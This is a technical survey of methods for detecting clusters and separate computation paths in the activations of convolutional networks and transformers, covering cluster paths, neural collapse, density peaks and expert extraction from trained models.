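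In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Bäuerle and colleagues found that red trucks formed a pattern in both the training and test images, but night scenes did so only in the training images. The usual practice of running k-means ten times and keeping the best fit does not test stability, because every run uses the same inputs and the other nine results are discarded.

### Joining labels from separate layers

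Cluster 3 in one layer has no special connection with cluster 3 in the next. The layers are linked by the inputs that pass through both. For clusters a and b in consecutive layers, İrsoy and Alpaydın count

F(a, b) = the number of inputs in cluster a of layer l and cluster b of layer l + 1.

A Sankey diagram, a type of flow chart, shows these counts. Each cluster is a node, and the width of the band between two clusters shows how many inputs go from one to the other.

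The method was tested on a small network that classified MNIST digits with 99.25% accuracy. The first layer was ignored because it was expected to contain only basic filters, and k-means formed 30 clusters in the second layer and 15 in the third. Four paths accounted for 97.3% of the zeros, with shares of 27.0%, 24.9%, 23.2% and 22.2%. Each path started in a different second-layer cluster with its own writing style, and all four led to cluster 7 in the third layer. These could be four distinct styles, but k-means would also produce similar shares if it cut one continuous range of handwriting into four. The rarely used paths helped to find odd cases, such as a few zeros that passed through a cluster of mostly sixes.

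The same approach gave less tidy results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labels such as "hat" and "rosy cheeks". Faces labelled "rosy cheeks" mostly passed through two clusters in the last hidden layer, but sample images suggested that the clusters differed in hair colour.

İrsoy and Alpaydın also applied the method to a recurrent network that read the pen movements of handwritten digits one step at a time. Because the network applies the same weights at every step, they could use one set of clusters throughout, and each label meant the same thing at every step. At first, the digits 2, 3 and 7 shared a cluster. Sevens left it once their downward stroke was long enough to distinguish them, and threes later separated from twos.

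A Sankey diagram does not always show complete paths. Suppose 50 inputs go from cluster A to C and 50 from B to C, and then half of those 100 go to D and half to E. The counts would be the same whether all 50 inputs from A went on to D or only 25 did. İrsoy and Alpaydın colour the bands by class, which helps only when inputs on different paths also belong to different classes. To recover the paths, a researcher has to keep each input's full sequence of cluster labels.

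Another way to link clusters is to measure their overlap. Wulff and colleagues use Jaccard similarity and the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared inputs by the size of the smaller cluster. If a cluster of 100 inputs splits into groups of 60 and 40, both groups have an overlap coefficient of 1 with the original, but Jaccard similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. When each cluster should have one counterpart, the Hungarian algorithm can find the pairing with the greatest total overlap. GR00T runs its movement layers four times for each action, and Wulff and colleagues found that cluster membership within a layer was stable across the four passes.

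Xie and colleagues use an encoding that covers every layer, so they can cluster the inputs once and do not need to join labels across layers. They then describe each cluster by the union of its members' critical units. Each input gets only one label, which cannot show that two groups separate in one layer and rejoin in another.

### Cluster paths and their four measures

Kroeger and Bindschaedler's method keeps the full sequence of cluster labels across layers. They run k-means on each chosen layer and store the centres. For a new input, they find the nearest centre in each layer and list the labels in order. An input nearest to centre 2 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 1 in the third has the cluster path 2 → 5 → 1. They propose four measures for assessing a set of paths.

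**Path complexity** is the number of paths that could occur:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L,

where Kₗ is the number of clusters in layer l and L is the number of layers. In a network that they trained on images with a planted colour cue, the four layers had 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, so there were 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible paths. A fifth layer with three clusters would raise this to 72.

**Weighted purity** measures how far the inputs on each path belong to one class:

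purity = (1/n) Σ_γ max_j n(γ, j),

where n is the number of inputs and n(γ, j) is the number on path γ that belong to class j. If one path has 90 blond and 10 brown-haired people and another has 20 brown-haired people, the purity is (90 + 20)/120, or about 0.92. Splitting a path can never lower the score, and it reaches 1 if every input has its own path, so purity is only comparable between analyses with similar numbers of paths.

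**Path agreement** measures how stable a path is when the input changes slightly:

agreement = 1 − d/L,

where d is the number of layers in which the original and altered inputs have different labels. The paths 2 → 1 → 2 → 4 and 1 → 1 → 2 → 4 have an agreement of 0.75. The overall score is the average across inputs.

**Decision-alignment faithfulness** measures how well the path alone predicts the network's output. Each path becomes a binary vector with a block for each layer. With three clusters per layer, 0 → 2 → 1 becomes 100 001 010. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns to predict the network's answer from these vectors. The score is

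faithfulness = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(γᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer for input i, g(γᵢ) is the forest's prediction from its path, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the forest on 80% of the inputs and keep 20% for testing. A forest that always guesses the most common answer would already score that answer's share, so a faithfulness of 80% means less when one class dominates.

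### Results on hair colour

Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small convolutional network to classify CelebA faces as bald, black-haired, blond, brown-haired or gray-haired. It reached 87% accuracy on test images. They then clustered the outputs of the last convolutional block and two fully connected layers, as well as the five final class scores. They used 10,000 training images and started with five clusters per layer.

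| Layers used | Clusters in final layer | Possible paths | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final only | 5 | 5 | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 1 | 125 | 78% |
| All four | 5 | 625 | 81% |
| All four | 10 | 1,250 | 88% |
| All four | 15 | 1,875 | About 90% |

They conclude that the earlier layers add useful information about the network's decision. However, the final class scores completely determine that decision, because the network picks the class with the highest score. The 71% therefore shows how much information k-means discarded when it reduced those scores to five labels, and that the five clusters did not match the five predicted classes. The earlier layers partly restore information that was already in the final scores.

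Of the 625 possible paths, 131 occurred. The ten most common covered about 60% of the images, and the top 40 covered 93%. The researchers looked at images from individual paths and found two groups of gray-haired people whose paths differed only in the first clustered layer. One group included men and women in photographs with yellow and pink tints, and the other contained men in formal suits. The paths of two groups of blond people also differed only in that layer. One group had warm backgrounds, and the other had plain black or white ones.

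Small amounts of random noise in the images left at least 97% of the labels unchanged. With more noise, agreement fell to 90% and accuracy to 93%. Moving the images by up to 5% of their width and height reduced agreement to 81% and accuracy to 91%. The network got only 86% of validation images right, yet this accuracy is 100% for unaltered images, so it appears to measure how often the network kept its original answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see changing paths as an early warning that the network's internal processing has shifted. A simpler explanation is that many images lie close to a k-means boundary. Small changes would rarely move an input across a wide gap between clusters, so low agreement may mean that the gaps are narrow or absent.

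They also built a version that detects unfamiliar inputs. It fits a Gaussian mixture to six statistics from each layer, such as the mean, maximum and variance of the activations. An input that looks improbable at a layer gets the label −1 there, and the method flags inputs whose complete path is rare in the training data. Its average score for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the six statistics would be the same if all the activations moved to different units. The paths therefore don't record which units were involved, so they cannot identify a computation path.

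### Paths without clusters

All the k-means methods assume that each layer has clusters. If İrsoy and Alpaydın's procedure were set to five clusters per layer and applied to the radio receiver, it would return five clusters in each layer, probably corresponding to different ranges of noise, and the diagram would show clear bands between them.

The small number of paths that occur is not good evidence of separate routes either. Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line and four layers all keep them in the same order. Five clusters per layer cut the line in four places, so the four layers make at most 16 cuts, which divide the line into at most 17 segments. Each segment has its own path, so at most 17 of the 625 possible paths would occur, even though the inputs have no groups in any layer. Only a few paths occur because inputs close together in one layer tend to stay close in the next. Evidence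 of anything more requires comparing the number of paths with the number from continuous simulated inputs passed through the same network.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that cluster paths show correlation between layers, not causation. The network misclassified one image in the group of gray-haired men in suits, and they suggest that clothing and hair shade very likely guided its decision. But the path shows only that the network's activations for this image resembled those for the others. To test whether clothing mattered, a researcher could change the suit in the image, or alter the units that distinguish the two gray-haired groups, and check whether the predicted hair colour changes.

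## What has been found in convolutional networks?

Image classifiers form clear clusters of inputs in their last few layers, where the training objective more or less requires them. There is less evidence of clusters in earlier layers. The most direct evidence comes from a very deep network, which separates ImageNet photographs into two large clusters in layers well before those that separate the classes.

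### The Hopkins statistic as a training tool

Researchers have used versions of the Hopkins statistic to train networks, but not to find separate computation paths. Chen, Gautier and Aydore (2020) designed *DropCluster* to make dropout work better in convolutional layers. Setting random units to zero has little effect there, because neighbouring positions in a channel have similar values. DropCluster therefore divides each channel into 15 patches of adjacent pixels whose values vary together, and sets whole patches to zero during training.

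To check that channels contain such patches, they defined a Spatial Hopkins statistic:

S = Σz / (Σz + Σw).

Here w is the average difference between a random pixel's value and the values of its eight neighbours, and z is the average difference between those neighbours and another random pixel. S is about 0.5 if the pixels are in random order and higher if adjacent pixels are similar. The points are pixels within one channel, so S measures the spatial layout of a feature map and cannot show whether images form groups. S can also be high without separate patches, as in a 16 × 16 map whose values rise steadily from left to right, where S is about 0.87.

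In the first layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, most channels scored close to 1 and some close to 0. Chen and colleagues interpret the low scores as a lack of structure, but by their definition a channel without structure scores 0.5. Apart from edge and sampling effects, S can't fall below about 1/3, because the average difference between neighbours is at most twice the average difference between random pixels. The channels near 0 may have had the same value almost everywhere. Both sums would then be zero, and software that guards against division by zero could return 0.

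S moved towards 0.5 in deeper layers, where the maps are smaller, so the researchers used DropCluster only after the first convolutional layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, DropCluster gave 63.0% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for silencing square blocks and 60.8% without dropout.

Vaaras and Airaksinen did calculate H from one vector per input, but in small fully connected networks. They added a "Hopkins loss" to the training objective, which penalises the difference between H and a chosen target:

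L = 0.75 × classification loss + 0.25 × |H − target|.

The targets for H were 0.01 for evenly spaced vectors, 0.5 for random ones and 0.99 for clustered ones. They trained 100 networks with each target on emotional speech, film reviews and images of clothing. On average, H moved towards its target by only 0.09 to 0.12. Accuracy generally did not fall for speech or images, and it rose for film reviews with all three targets. Because opposite targets both helped, the gain probably didn't come from any particular arrangement of the vectors. The changes in H were too small to show whether a classifier can work equally well without clusters.

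The networks trained without the Hopkins loss also had values of H in the range that Vaaras and Airaksinen describe as clustered. But H can also fall in this range when the data form a single cluster. Vaaras and Airaksinen also trained autoencoders, which compress each input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. In one that compressed speech recordings to two numbers, H was 0.89 before any training, when all the inputs formed a single large cluster.

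### Why clusters are expected in the last layers

A classifier's final layer computes a score for each class from the previous layer's activation vector. The usual loss keeps falling as the correct score moves further above the others, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Training therefore continues to push vectors of the same class together and vectors of different classes apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho named the end point of this process "neural collapse" in 2020. In the ideal case, every training image of a class has the same vector, the class average. The class averages are all the same distance from the overall average. With C classes, the cosine between any two, measured from the overall average, is −1/(C − 1), which is an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes.

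A network close to this state would pass almost any clustering test on its second-to-last layer, with one cluster per class. This would mostly confirm that the network had fitted its training labels, and would not show that it used different computation paths for different classes.

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, found that this separation appears even when the labels are meaningless. They measured how well each pair of classes was separated at every layer of a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. For each pair, they joined all the images into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links S between images of different classes. The Henze–Penrose (HP) statistic is

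HP = 1 − S(m + n) / (2mn),

where m and n are the numbers of images in the two classes. With 1,000 images in each class, 100 links between them give an HP of 0.9. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, about half of the 1,999 links join different classes and HP is close to 0.

The researchers averaged HP over all 45 pairs of ten classes. They compared each layer before and after training with permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the "before" and "after" labels on the values. The table shows the change in average HP on training images across five networks for each task.

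| Layer | CIFAR-10, true labels | CIFAR-10, random labels | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | −0.008 to 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.000 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Third convolution | 0.097 to 0.168 | −0.021 to 0.009 | 0.000 to 0.001 |
| First fully connected layer, after ReLU | 0.237 to 0.279 | 0.233 to 0.246 | 0.010 to 0.012 |
| Final layer, class scores | 0.610 to 0.718 | 0.989 to 1.002 | 0.152 to 0.234 |

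With random labels, the classes went from completely mixed to almost perfectly separated, but nearly all of the change happened in the fully connected layers. With true CIFAR-10 labels, separation also increased significantly in the third and fourth convolutional layers. The MNIST classes were already well separated in the raw pixels, with an HP above 0.9 for every pair, so the convolutional layers could increase their separation only slightly.

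In the untrained networks, the average HP changed little from one layer to the next until the last layer, so most of the separation in these networks came from the pixels. Waagen and colleagues' p-values are less certain than they look, because each class appears in nine of the 45 pairs and the values for the pairs are therefore not independent.

HP also needs labels, and it can be high without a gap between classes. If 2,000 points lie along a line, with the left half in one class and the right half in the other, only one link joins the classes. HP is then 0.999, even though the points form one continuous group.

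### Density peaks in ImageNet classifiers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for groups without using labels. They recorded a trained ResNet152's activation vectors for 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. They then used density-peak clustering, with an added step that merges two peaks if the density between them is not much lower than at the peaks.

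| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two large peaks, one with more animals and the other with more artefacts |
| 142 | The same two, holding 97% of the images |
| 148 | Smaller peaks, including ones for insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| Output | Peaks for individual classes |

The early layers removed the division by brightness, which doesn't help identify objects. The later density peaks formed a hierarchy. When the researchers joined the output layer's peaks in order of the density between them, the resulting tree separated mammals from other animals and placed similar dog breeds close together.

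The division between animals and artefacts is the most direct evidence in these studies that a convolutional network sorts its inputs into a few broad groups midway through. But the peaks match the two categories only loosely. At layer 142, the adjusted Rand index between them was 0.22, which would mean that about 73% of the images were in the peak that matched their category if the peaks and categories were all of equal size.

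Individual classes appeared much later. Doimo and colleagues found that, on average, only 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class at layer 142, but 72% did by the end of the network. The adjusted Rand index for the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55 over the same layers. They compare this to nucleation, in which crystals suddenly begin to form in a liquid. Ten other networks, including VGG and DenseNet models, also had a sharp late rise in the share of neighbours from the same class.

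Images' nearest neighbours also changed abruptly at layer 142, where only 55% stayed the same, compared with about 95% between most consecutive layers before it. The network changes the size of its feature maps at this point, which may account for part of the drop. The images came from the training set, so the class peaks may be sharper than they would be for new photographs.

In the single peak at layer 34, the vectors lay roughly on a high-dimensional sphere, with very few images near its centre. These few images were "hubs", which are among the nearest neighbours of many other images. One was a neighbour of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The hubs were mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. In a layer like this, many of the nearest-neighbour distances in a Hopkins calculation could be measured to the same few images, so they would not be independent.

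### Groups inside a class

Networks can also separate kinds of image that their training labels do not distinguish. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, describe how another research group ran k-means on the vectors of a network trained on chest X-rays. Many of the images labelled as collapsed lungs formed a cluster in which the patients had chest drains. Drains are a treatment for the condition, so a network that identifies collapsed lungs by the drains is useless for diagnosing patients who have not yet been treated.

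Nguyen and Kornblith studied such groups systematically using BREEDS, a set of ImageNet classes arranged in a hierarchy. They trained networks to recognise only broad classes, each made up of several narrower ones. They then clustered the validation images of each broad class with an agglomerative algorithm and compared the clusters with the narrower classes. Their main score was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters match the narrower classes no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match.

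With the natural hierarchy, the scores were low but above zero throughout the network. The researchers then assigned the narrower classes to broad classes at random, so that one broad class might contain very different objects, and the scores rose substantially, especially near the end of the network. The researchers suggest that when the members of a class have little in common, the easiest solution is to learn separate features for each kind of object and combine them later. This resembles the idea of separate paths that rejoin, but the scores only show that the vectors became easier to group.

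In ResNet-50, the match was best at the end of the network. In VGG-16, it was best in the first of three fully connected layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, moved VGG-16's best match to an earlier layer but did not improve it. The depth at which clusters are clearest therefore depends partly on the architecture. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained linear classifiers to predict the narrower classes from each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores fluctuated. A linear classifier can use any direction that separates two kinds of image, but clustering finds the kinds only if that direction also has a large effect on distances.

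Networks trained from different random starting weights had very similar scores at each layer, but grouped the images in very different ways. Their groupings agreed much more in the later layers after the researchers randomised the hierarchy. Perhaps only very different kinds of image form distinct groups, and the algorithm splits a more continuous class in a different place each time. Or each network may form real groups of its own. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers set the number of clusters in advance.

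Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, tested whether networks that separate images within a class also perform better on new images. He trained more than 500 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying eight settings such as learning rate, depth and data augmentation. Some learned only the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five narrower ones. One of his five measures is a unit's selectivity for a narrower class:

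selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values before the ReLU for the narrower class, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the rest of the broad class. If the means are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the selectivity is 2. Another measure is the silhouette score of the narrower classes in each layer. A third compares how much a unit's values vary within a broad class and across all the images, and doesn't need the narrower labels.

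Carbonnelle compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by test performance, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the broad classes, the coefficient was between 0.70 and 0.73 for four of the five measures and 0.48 for the fifth. It was 0.47 for the best alternative, which measures the network's sensitivity to small changes in its weights.

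This is strong evidence that differences within classes accompany good performance, but weaker evidence of clusters. The variation-based measure would also be high if a unit's values were spread evenly across a class. The silhouette calculation uses the narrower labels as its clusters, so it doesn't show that an algorithm would find the same groups.

The results for single units fit the idea of a subnetwork more closely. The most selective unit for each narrower class was enough to give a coefficient of 0.69, and including too many units lowered it. Carbonnelle takes this as a sign that a small part of the network extracts each group. In one network, a unit learned to separate rockets from the other vehicles in their broad class, although the training labels did not distinguish them. But few of the 100 narrower classes had such a selective unit, and he did not silence the units to test whether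 the network needed them.

### What survives neural collapse

Neural collapse appears to contradict these results, because it should remove all differences within a class. Carbonnelle's measurements show some of this effect. All four of his layer-by-layer measures tended to rise with depth, but the two based on variation fell sharply in the second-to-last layer. The two based on the narrower labels did not fall there, because they compare images only with others of the same broad class.

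Nguyen and Kornblith describe a 2022 experiment in which Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and trained networks for long enough to produce neural collapse. Clustering the vectors within a merged class could still recover the two original classes.

Both results can be true because real networks only approach full collapse. Suppose a class contains two groups 10 units apart, each 1 unit wide. If training shrinks every distance within the class by a factor of 1,000, the groups end up 0.01 units apart, but the gap is still ten times their width. The Hopkins statistic and silhouette score within that class would not change, because both depend only on ratios of distances. However, a difference of 0.01 would have almost no effect on the class scores if the classes were 10 units apart. Clusters within a class can therefore be easy to detect even when the difference between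 them barely affects the next layer's output.

The amount of structure that remains also depends on the loss. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 with squared error instead of the usual loss, the narrower classes were about as easy to recover in most layers but harder in the last few. They suggest that squared error fits the training classes too closely.

### How units come to favour certain groups

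*Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) presents an explanation for how these groups arise during training. The paper studies a simple network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. The network's inputs were lists of 500 numbers built from 30 patterns, each with five entries set to 1, plus random noise. The patterns were divided between two classes, and the training labels gave only the class.

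During training, each influential unit began to respond more strongly to some patterns of a class than to others. Patterns that already produced high values in the unit came to produce higher ones, and those that produced low values came to produce lower ones. The researchers call this "winner-take-most". Some units ended up separating patterns of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes.

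The explanation depends on how ReLU affects learning. Training adjusts a unit's weights w according to the gradient

∂L/∂w = Σⱼ gⱼ · 1[zⱼ > 0] · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is input j, zⱼ is the unit's weighted sum for that input, and gⱼ is the effect of the unit's output on the loss. The term 1[zⱼ > 0] is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is silent, so only inputs that activate the unit affect its weights. Suppose a unit is active for 400 examples of pattern A and 100 examples of pattern B, both from the same class. Pattern A then has about four times as much influence on the unit.

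At first, this does little harm to pattern B. But by about the sixth pass through the data, the network classifies most examples correctly, and the remaining loss comes mainly from difficult examples whose noise makes them resemble the other class. These examples pull the weights in the opposite direction from the ordinary ones. Pattern A has enough active examples to offset this pull, but pattern B does not. Pattern B therefore activates the unit less often, which further reduces its influence on the weights. Other units, with different starting weights, respond more strongly to pattern B instead.

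The effect disappeared when Peiffer and colleagues removed the ReLU, used only one hidden unit or reduced the noise in the training data. The units then distinguished only the two classes, and accuracy was about 80%. In an earlier version of the work, Carbonnelle also found the effect in fully connected networks trained on MNIST with the ten digits merged into two classes.

This is a plausible explanation of how ordinary training could produce units that serve different groups of inputs. But the data in the main experiment already contained 30 groups, and none of these networks was convolutional. The results therefore don't show whether photographs contain such groups or whether deep convolutional networks learn in the same way.

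### Clusters of image parts

The groups in a convolutional layer may consist of parts of images rather than whole images. In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) treat each position in a feature map as a separate point, described by the vector of all channel values at that position. A Gaussian mixture assigns each vector to one of K clusters, which they call visual words, so each image gets one label per position.

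They connect the words in two layers by counting which lower-layer words appear in the area that feeds each higher-layer word. The contribution of lower word t to higher word s is

score = Q · log(P(t | s) / P(t)),

where Q is the number of times t appears in that area, P(t | s) is how common t is beneath s, and P(t) is how common it is overall. If a word covers 2% of all positions but 10% of those beneath a "monkey face" word, the logarithm is 1.61. Four appearances then give a score of 6.4. Starting from the predicted class, the algorithm keeps the words with the highest scores in each layer and works backwards. In one example, words for a monkey's eye and face in a lower layer lead to a word for its face in a higher one.

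These graphs describe how parts combine, with many branches active at once in the same image, rather than assigning each image to one of several routes. For fully connected layers, though, Konforti and colleagues use one vector per input and estimate the probability of moving from each cluster in one layer to each cluster in the next, which is a probabilistic version of a cluster path. In both cases, the researchers choose the number of clusters in advance, so the graphs don't test whether separate groups exist.

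A mapper graph, a tool from topology, can also describe the shape of a layer's vectors. It is built by dividing the vectors into overlapping ranges of some quantity, such as length, and clustering the vectors in each range. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if they share vectors. A continuous band of vectors appears as a chain of nodes, which forks where the band splits. The graph can therefore reveal branches with no gap between them, which an ordinary clustering test would miss. But the number of nodes and forks depends on the chosen ranges and clustering settings.

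### Where the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, which explains some of the differences in their results.

| Study | What each point represents | Use of labels | Where structure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A pixel in one channel | None for the statistic | First layer, weaker with depth |
| Waagen and colleagues | An image | To define the groups | From the third convolution on CIFAR-10 |
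| Doimo and colleagues | An image | To describe the peaks | Two groups midway, classes near the end |
| Nguyen and Kornblith | An image within a broad class | To score the clusters | Mostly later layers, depending on architecture |
| Carbonnelle | An image, or one unit's response to it | For three of five measures | Increases with depth, with a late fall in variation |

The findings differ most clearly on how suddenly classes separate. Waagen and colleagues found that separation increased gradually, starting in the third of four convolutional layers, while Doimo and colleagues found almost no ordering by class until the last few layers of a much deeper network. Doimo and colleagues attribute the more gradual separation in other studies to simpler data, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 lack ImageNet's many levels of categories.

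The choice of measure probably contributes too. At layer 142 of ResNet152, only 10% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. The other 90% were divided among 299 classes, or about 0.3% each, so an image's own class was about 33 times as common among its neighbours as the average other class. The HP statistic compares only two classes at a time, so it could already show strong separation between many pairs at that layer. Classes may separate more gradually in ImageNet networks than the sudden appearance of density peaks suggests.

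## What has been found in transformers?

One study of image transformers found clusters of tokens in the later layers but none in the earlier ones. In language models, the depth at which clusters appear depends on the prompt and on fine-tuning. Some of the methods behind these results could have reported no clusters, but others always return a fixed number of groups.

### Tokens, attention and the MLP block

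A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens and keeps one vector for each. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and usually a square patch of the image in an image model. A typical image becomes 196 patch tokens plus one "class" token, which the model uses to classify the image.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens by updating each vector with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also known as the feed-forward network, then processes every token separately. Each part adds its result to the token's vector. *cMoLLM at Scale* (2026) gives the standard formula for the MLP block:

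FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is one token's vector and σ is usually ReLU or GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. Without the biases, this is a sum over the hidden units:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) vᵢ,

where wᵢ holds the weights into unit i and vᵢ the weights out of it. Each unit adds its own vector vᵢ, scaled by its activation, and a silent unit adds nothing.

An MLP block processes each token separately, so the 197 tokens of one photograph can take 197 different paths through it. Averaging them would mix patches of sky with patches of fish, so studies of MLP blocks usually treat each token as a separate data point. Studies that need one point per prompt often use the last token, which can contain information from the whole text.

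### Extracting experts from an image transformer

Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, used clusters of tokens to turn trained image models into mixture-of-experts models. Their largest standard transformer was DeiT-B, an ImageNet classifier with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. They passed 640 images through each model, which gave 126,080 tokens per layer, and applied three steps to each MLP block:

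1. Cluster the tokens' hidden activations with HDBSCAN, which can also find no clusters. The minimum cluster size was 0.6% of the tokens, or about 757.
2. For each cluster, rank the hidden units by how much their activations vary within it, and keep the top units until they account for 80% of the total variance. With variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first two units are enough. The chosen units form an expert.
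3. Average the block's input vectors over the tokens in each cluster. Send every new token to the expert whose average has the highest cosine similarity to it, and compute only that expert's units.

Experts can share units, and the method deletes units that belong to no expert. It leaves layers without clusters unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 30 passes through the training data, using the original model's outputs as a guide. The appendix also covers Swin, a transformer that works in stages, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers.

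| Model | Original accuracy | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.7% | 67.6% | 78.1% | −31% |
| DeiT-B | 81.7% | 68.5% | 80.1% | −36% |
| Swin-B | 83.5% | 50.2% | 83.1% | −33% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 34.8% | 83.2% | −30% |

Accuracy before fine-tuning is better evidence about computation paths, because it describes the network as originally trained. At that stage, DeiT-B kept most of its accuracy when each token could use only one expert in layers with clusters. ConvNeXt-B lost more than half of its accuracy, then regained almost all of it after fine-tuning. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the original network had separate paths, since a network can learn to work with the new ones. Berisha and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt lost more because convolutions use their parameters more efficiently,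 so each removed unit matters more.

Because the method chooses units by variance, each expert consists of units that distinguish tokens within a cluster. A unit that responds strongly and equally to every token in the cluster has no variance there, so the method drops it, even if it sets the cluster apart. Choosing units by variance worked slightly better than choosing them by average activation. DeiT-S reached about 68% before fine-tuning and 78% after with variance, compared with 64% and 77% with average activation.

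### Which parts of the method matter?

To find out how much each step contributed, Berisha and colleagues replaced steps with random choices in DeiT-B and fine-tuned each version.

| Clusters | Units in each expert | Routing | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Random | 58.6% |
| HDBSCAN | Random | Random | 75.4% |
| HDBSCAN | Highest variance | Random | 77.7% |
| HDBSCAN | Highest variance | Most similar average | 80.1% |

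Using real clusters gave the largest gain, 16.8 percentage points, but this gain can't come from matching tokens to suitable units, because that version gave the experts random units and sent tokens to random experts. As described, the clusters could affect only the number and size of the experts and which layers stayed unchanged. For example, HDBSCAN leaves layers 0 to 5 intact, while random clusters may have led to cuts there.

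Only the last version sends tokens to the experts built for them, and it adds 2.4 points. This gain is the part of the ablation relevant to distinct computation paths. It may have been larger before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning gives the network a chance to adapt to random routing.

A comparison of clustering algorithms on DeiT-S gives better evidence that the groups themselves matter. The researchers set k-means to form as many clusters in each layer as HDBSCAN had found. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 47.3% with k-means and 67.6% with HDBSCAN, even though k-means saved fewer operations (23% compared with 31%). This may be partly because HDBSCAN can leave out tokens that lie between groups, while k-means has to include them.

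### Layers without clusters

In DeiT-B, HDBSCAN found clusters only in layers 6 to 11, and the average number of clusters rose from 7.7 in layer 6 to 11 in layer 11. In the smallest model, DeiT-T, clusters first appeared in layer 7. In Swin and ConvNeXt, they appeared only in the last two of four stages. Berisha and colleagues assume that a layer without clusters has not yet formed specialised subnetworks and is processing general features.

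The minimum cluster size alone makes this inference doubtful. The sample contains 640 class tokens, one per image, so even a tight, isolated group of all of them would be below the 757-token minimum. A group for one kind of object would usually be too small as well, because a cluster needs tokens from at least four images, and the 640 images average fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers tried minimum sizes from 0.05% to 1.5% and chose 0.6% to balance accuracy and computation, not to detect small groups.

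A layer can also use different units for different tokens without forming clusters. In the absolute-value network described earlier, positive and negative inputs use separate units, although there is no gap between their activation vectors. In the first ReLU layer of T5 that Li and colleagues examined, most units were active for less than a tenth of tokens, so an early layer can be highly selective. "General processing" should mean that most tokens rely on largely the same units. Researchers could test that directly by measuring how much the sets of important units overlap between tokens, or by silencing units and checking which tokens' predictions get worse.

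The clusters in later layers also need checking. HDBSCAN can return no clusters, so it does not force the data into groups, but the study did not compare the results with simulated data without groups. Tokens from the same image are also not independent, and similar patches from a few images could form a cluster. The results became more stable with more data. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of DeiT-S's final accuracy fell from 2.3 points with 320 images to 1.0 with 640 and 0.2 with 2,240.

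The routing becomes more selective with depth. In layer 6 of DeiT-B, tokens from goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs were spread fairly evenly over the experts. In layer 11, tokens from each class went to some experts clearly more often than to others. Three kinds of shark had similar routing patterns, which differed from the average over all classes. Four kinds of truck also had similar patterns, but these matched the overall average, so they are not evidence of a route specific to trucks.

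### Earlier work on groups of units

Expert extraction builds on research that grouped the units of language models instead of their inputs. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the hidden units in a fine-tuned T5-Large. They divided the units into groups of 32, either by clustering their incoming weights with balanced k-means or by linking units that were often active together. Each link's strength was the product of the two units' values, summed over the inputs that activated both. A small network then predicted which groups each input would need.

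Zhang and colleagues divided MLP units into groups and preserved more than 95% of the original performance while using 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters for each input. Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this, because if 5% of units were active at random, about 81% of the groups would contain at least one active unit. Either the active units are concentrated in certain groups, or a few strongly active units account for most of the output. Zhang and colleagues set the number of groups in advance, so they assumed that units form clusters, and they did not test whether inputs do. When Berisha and colleagues adapted the method to DeiT-B, accuracy was 57.2% before fine-tuning and 77.6% after, with 35% fewer operations.

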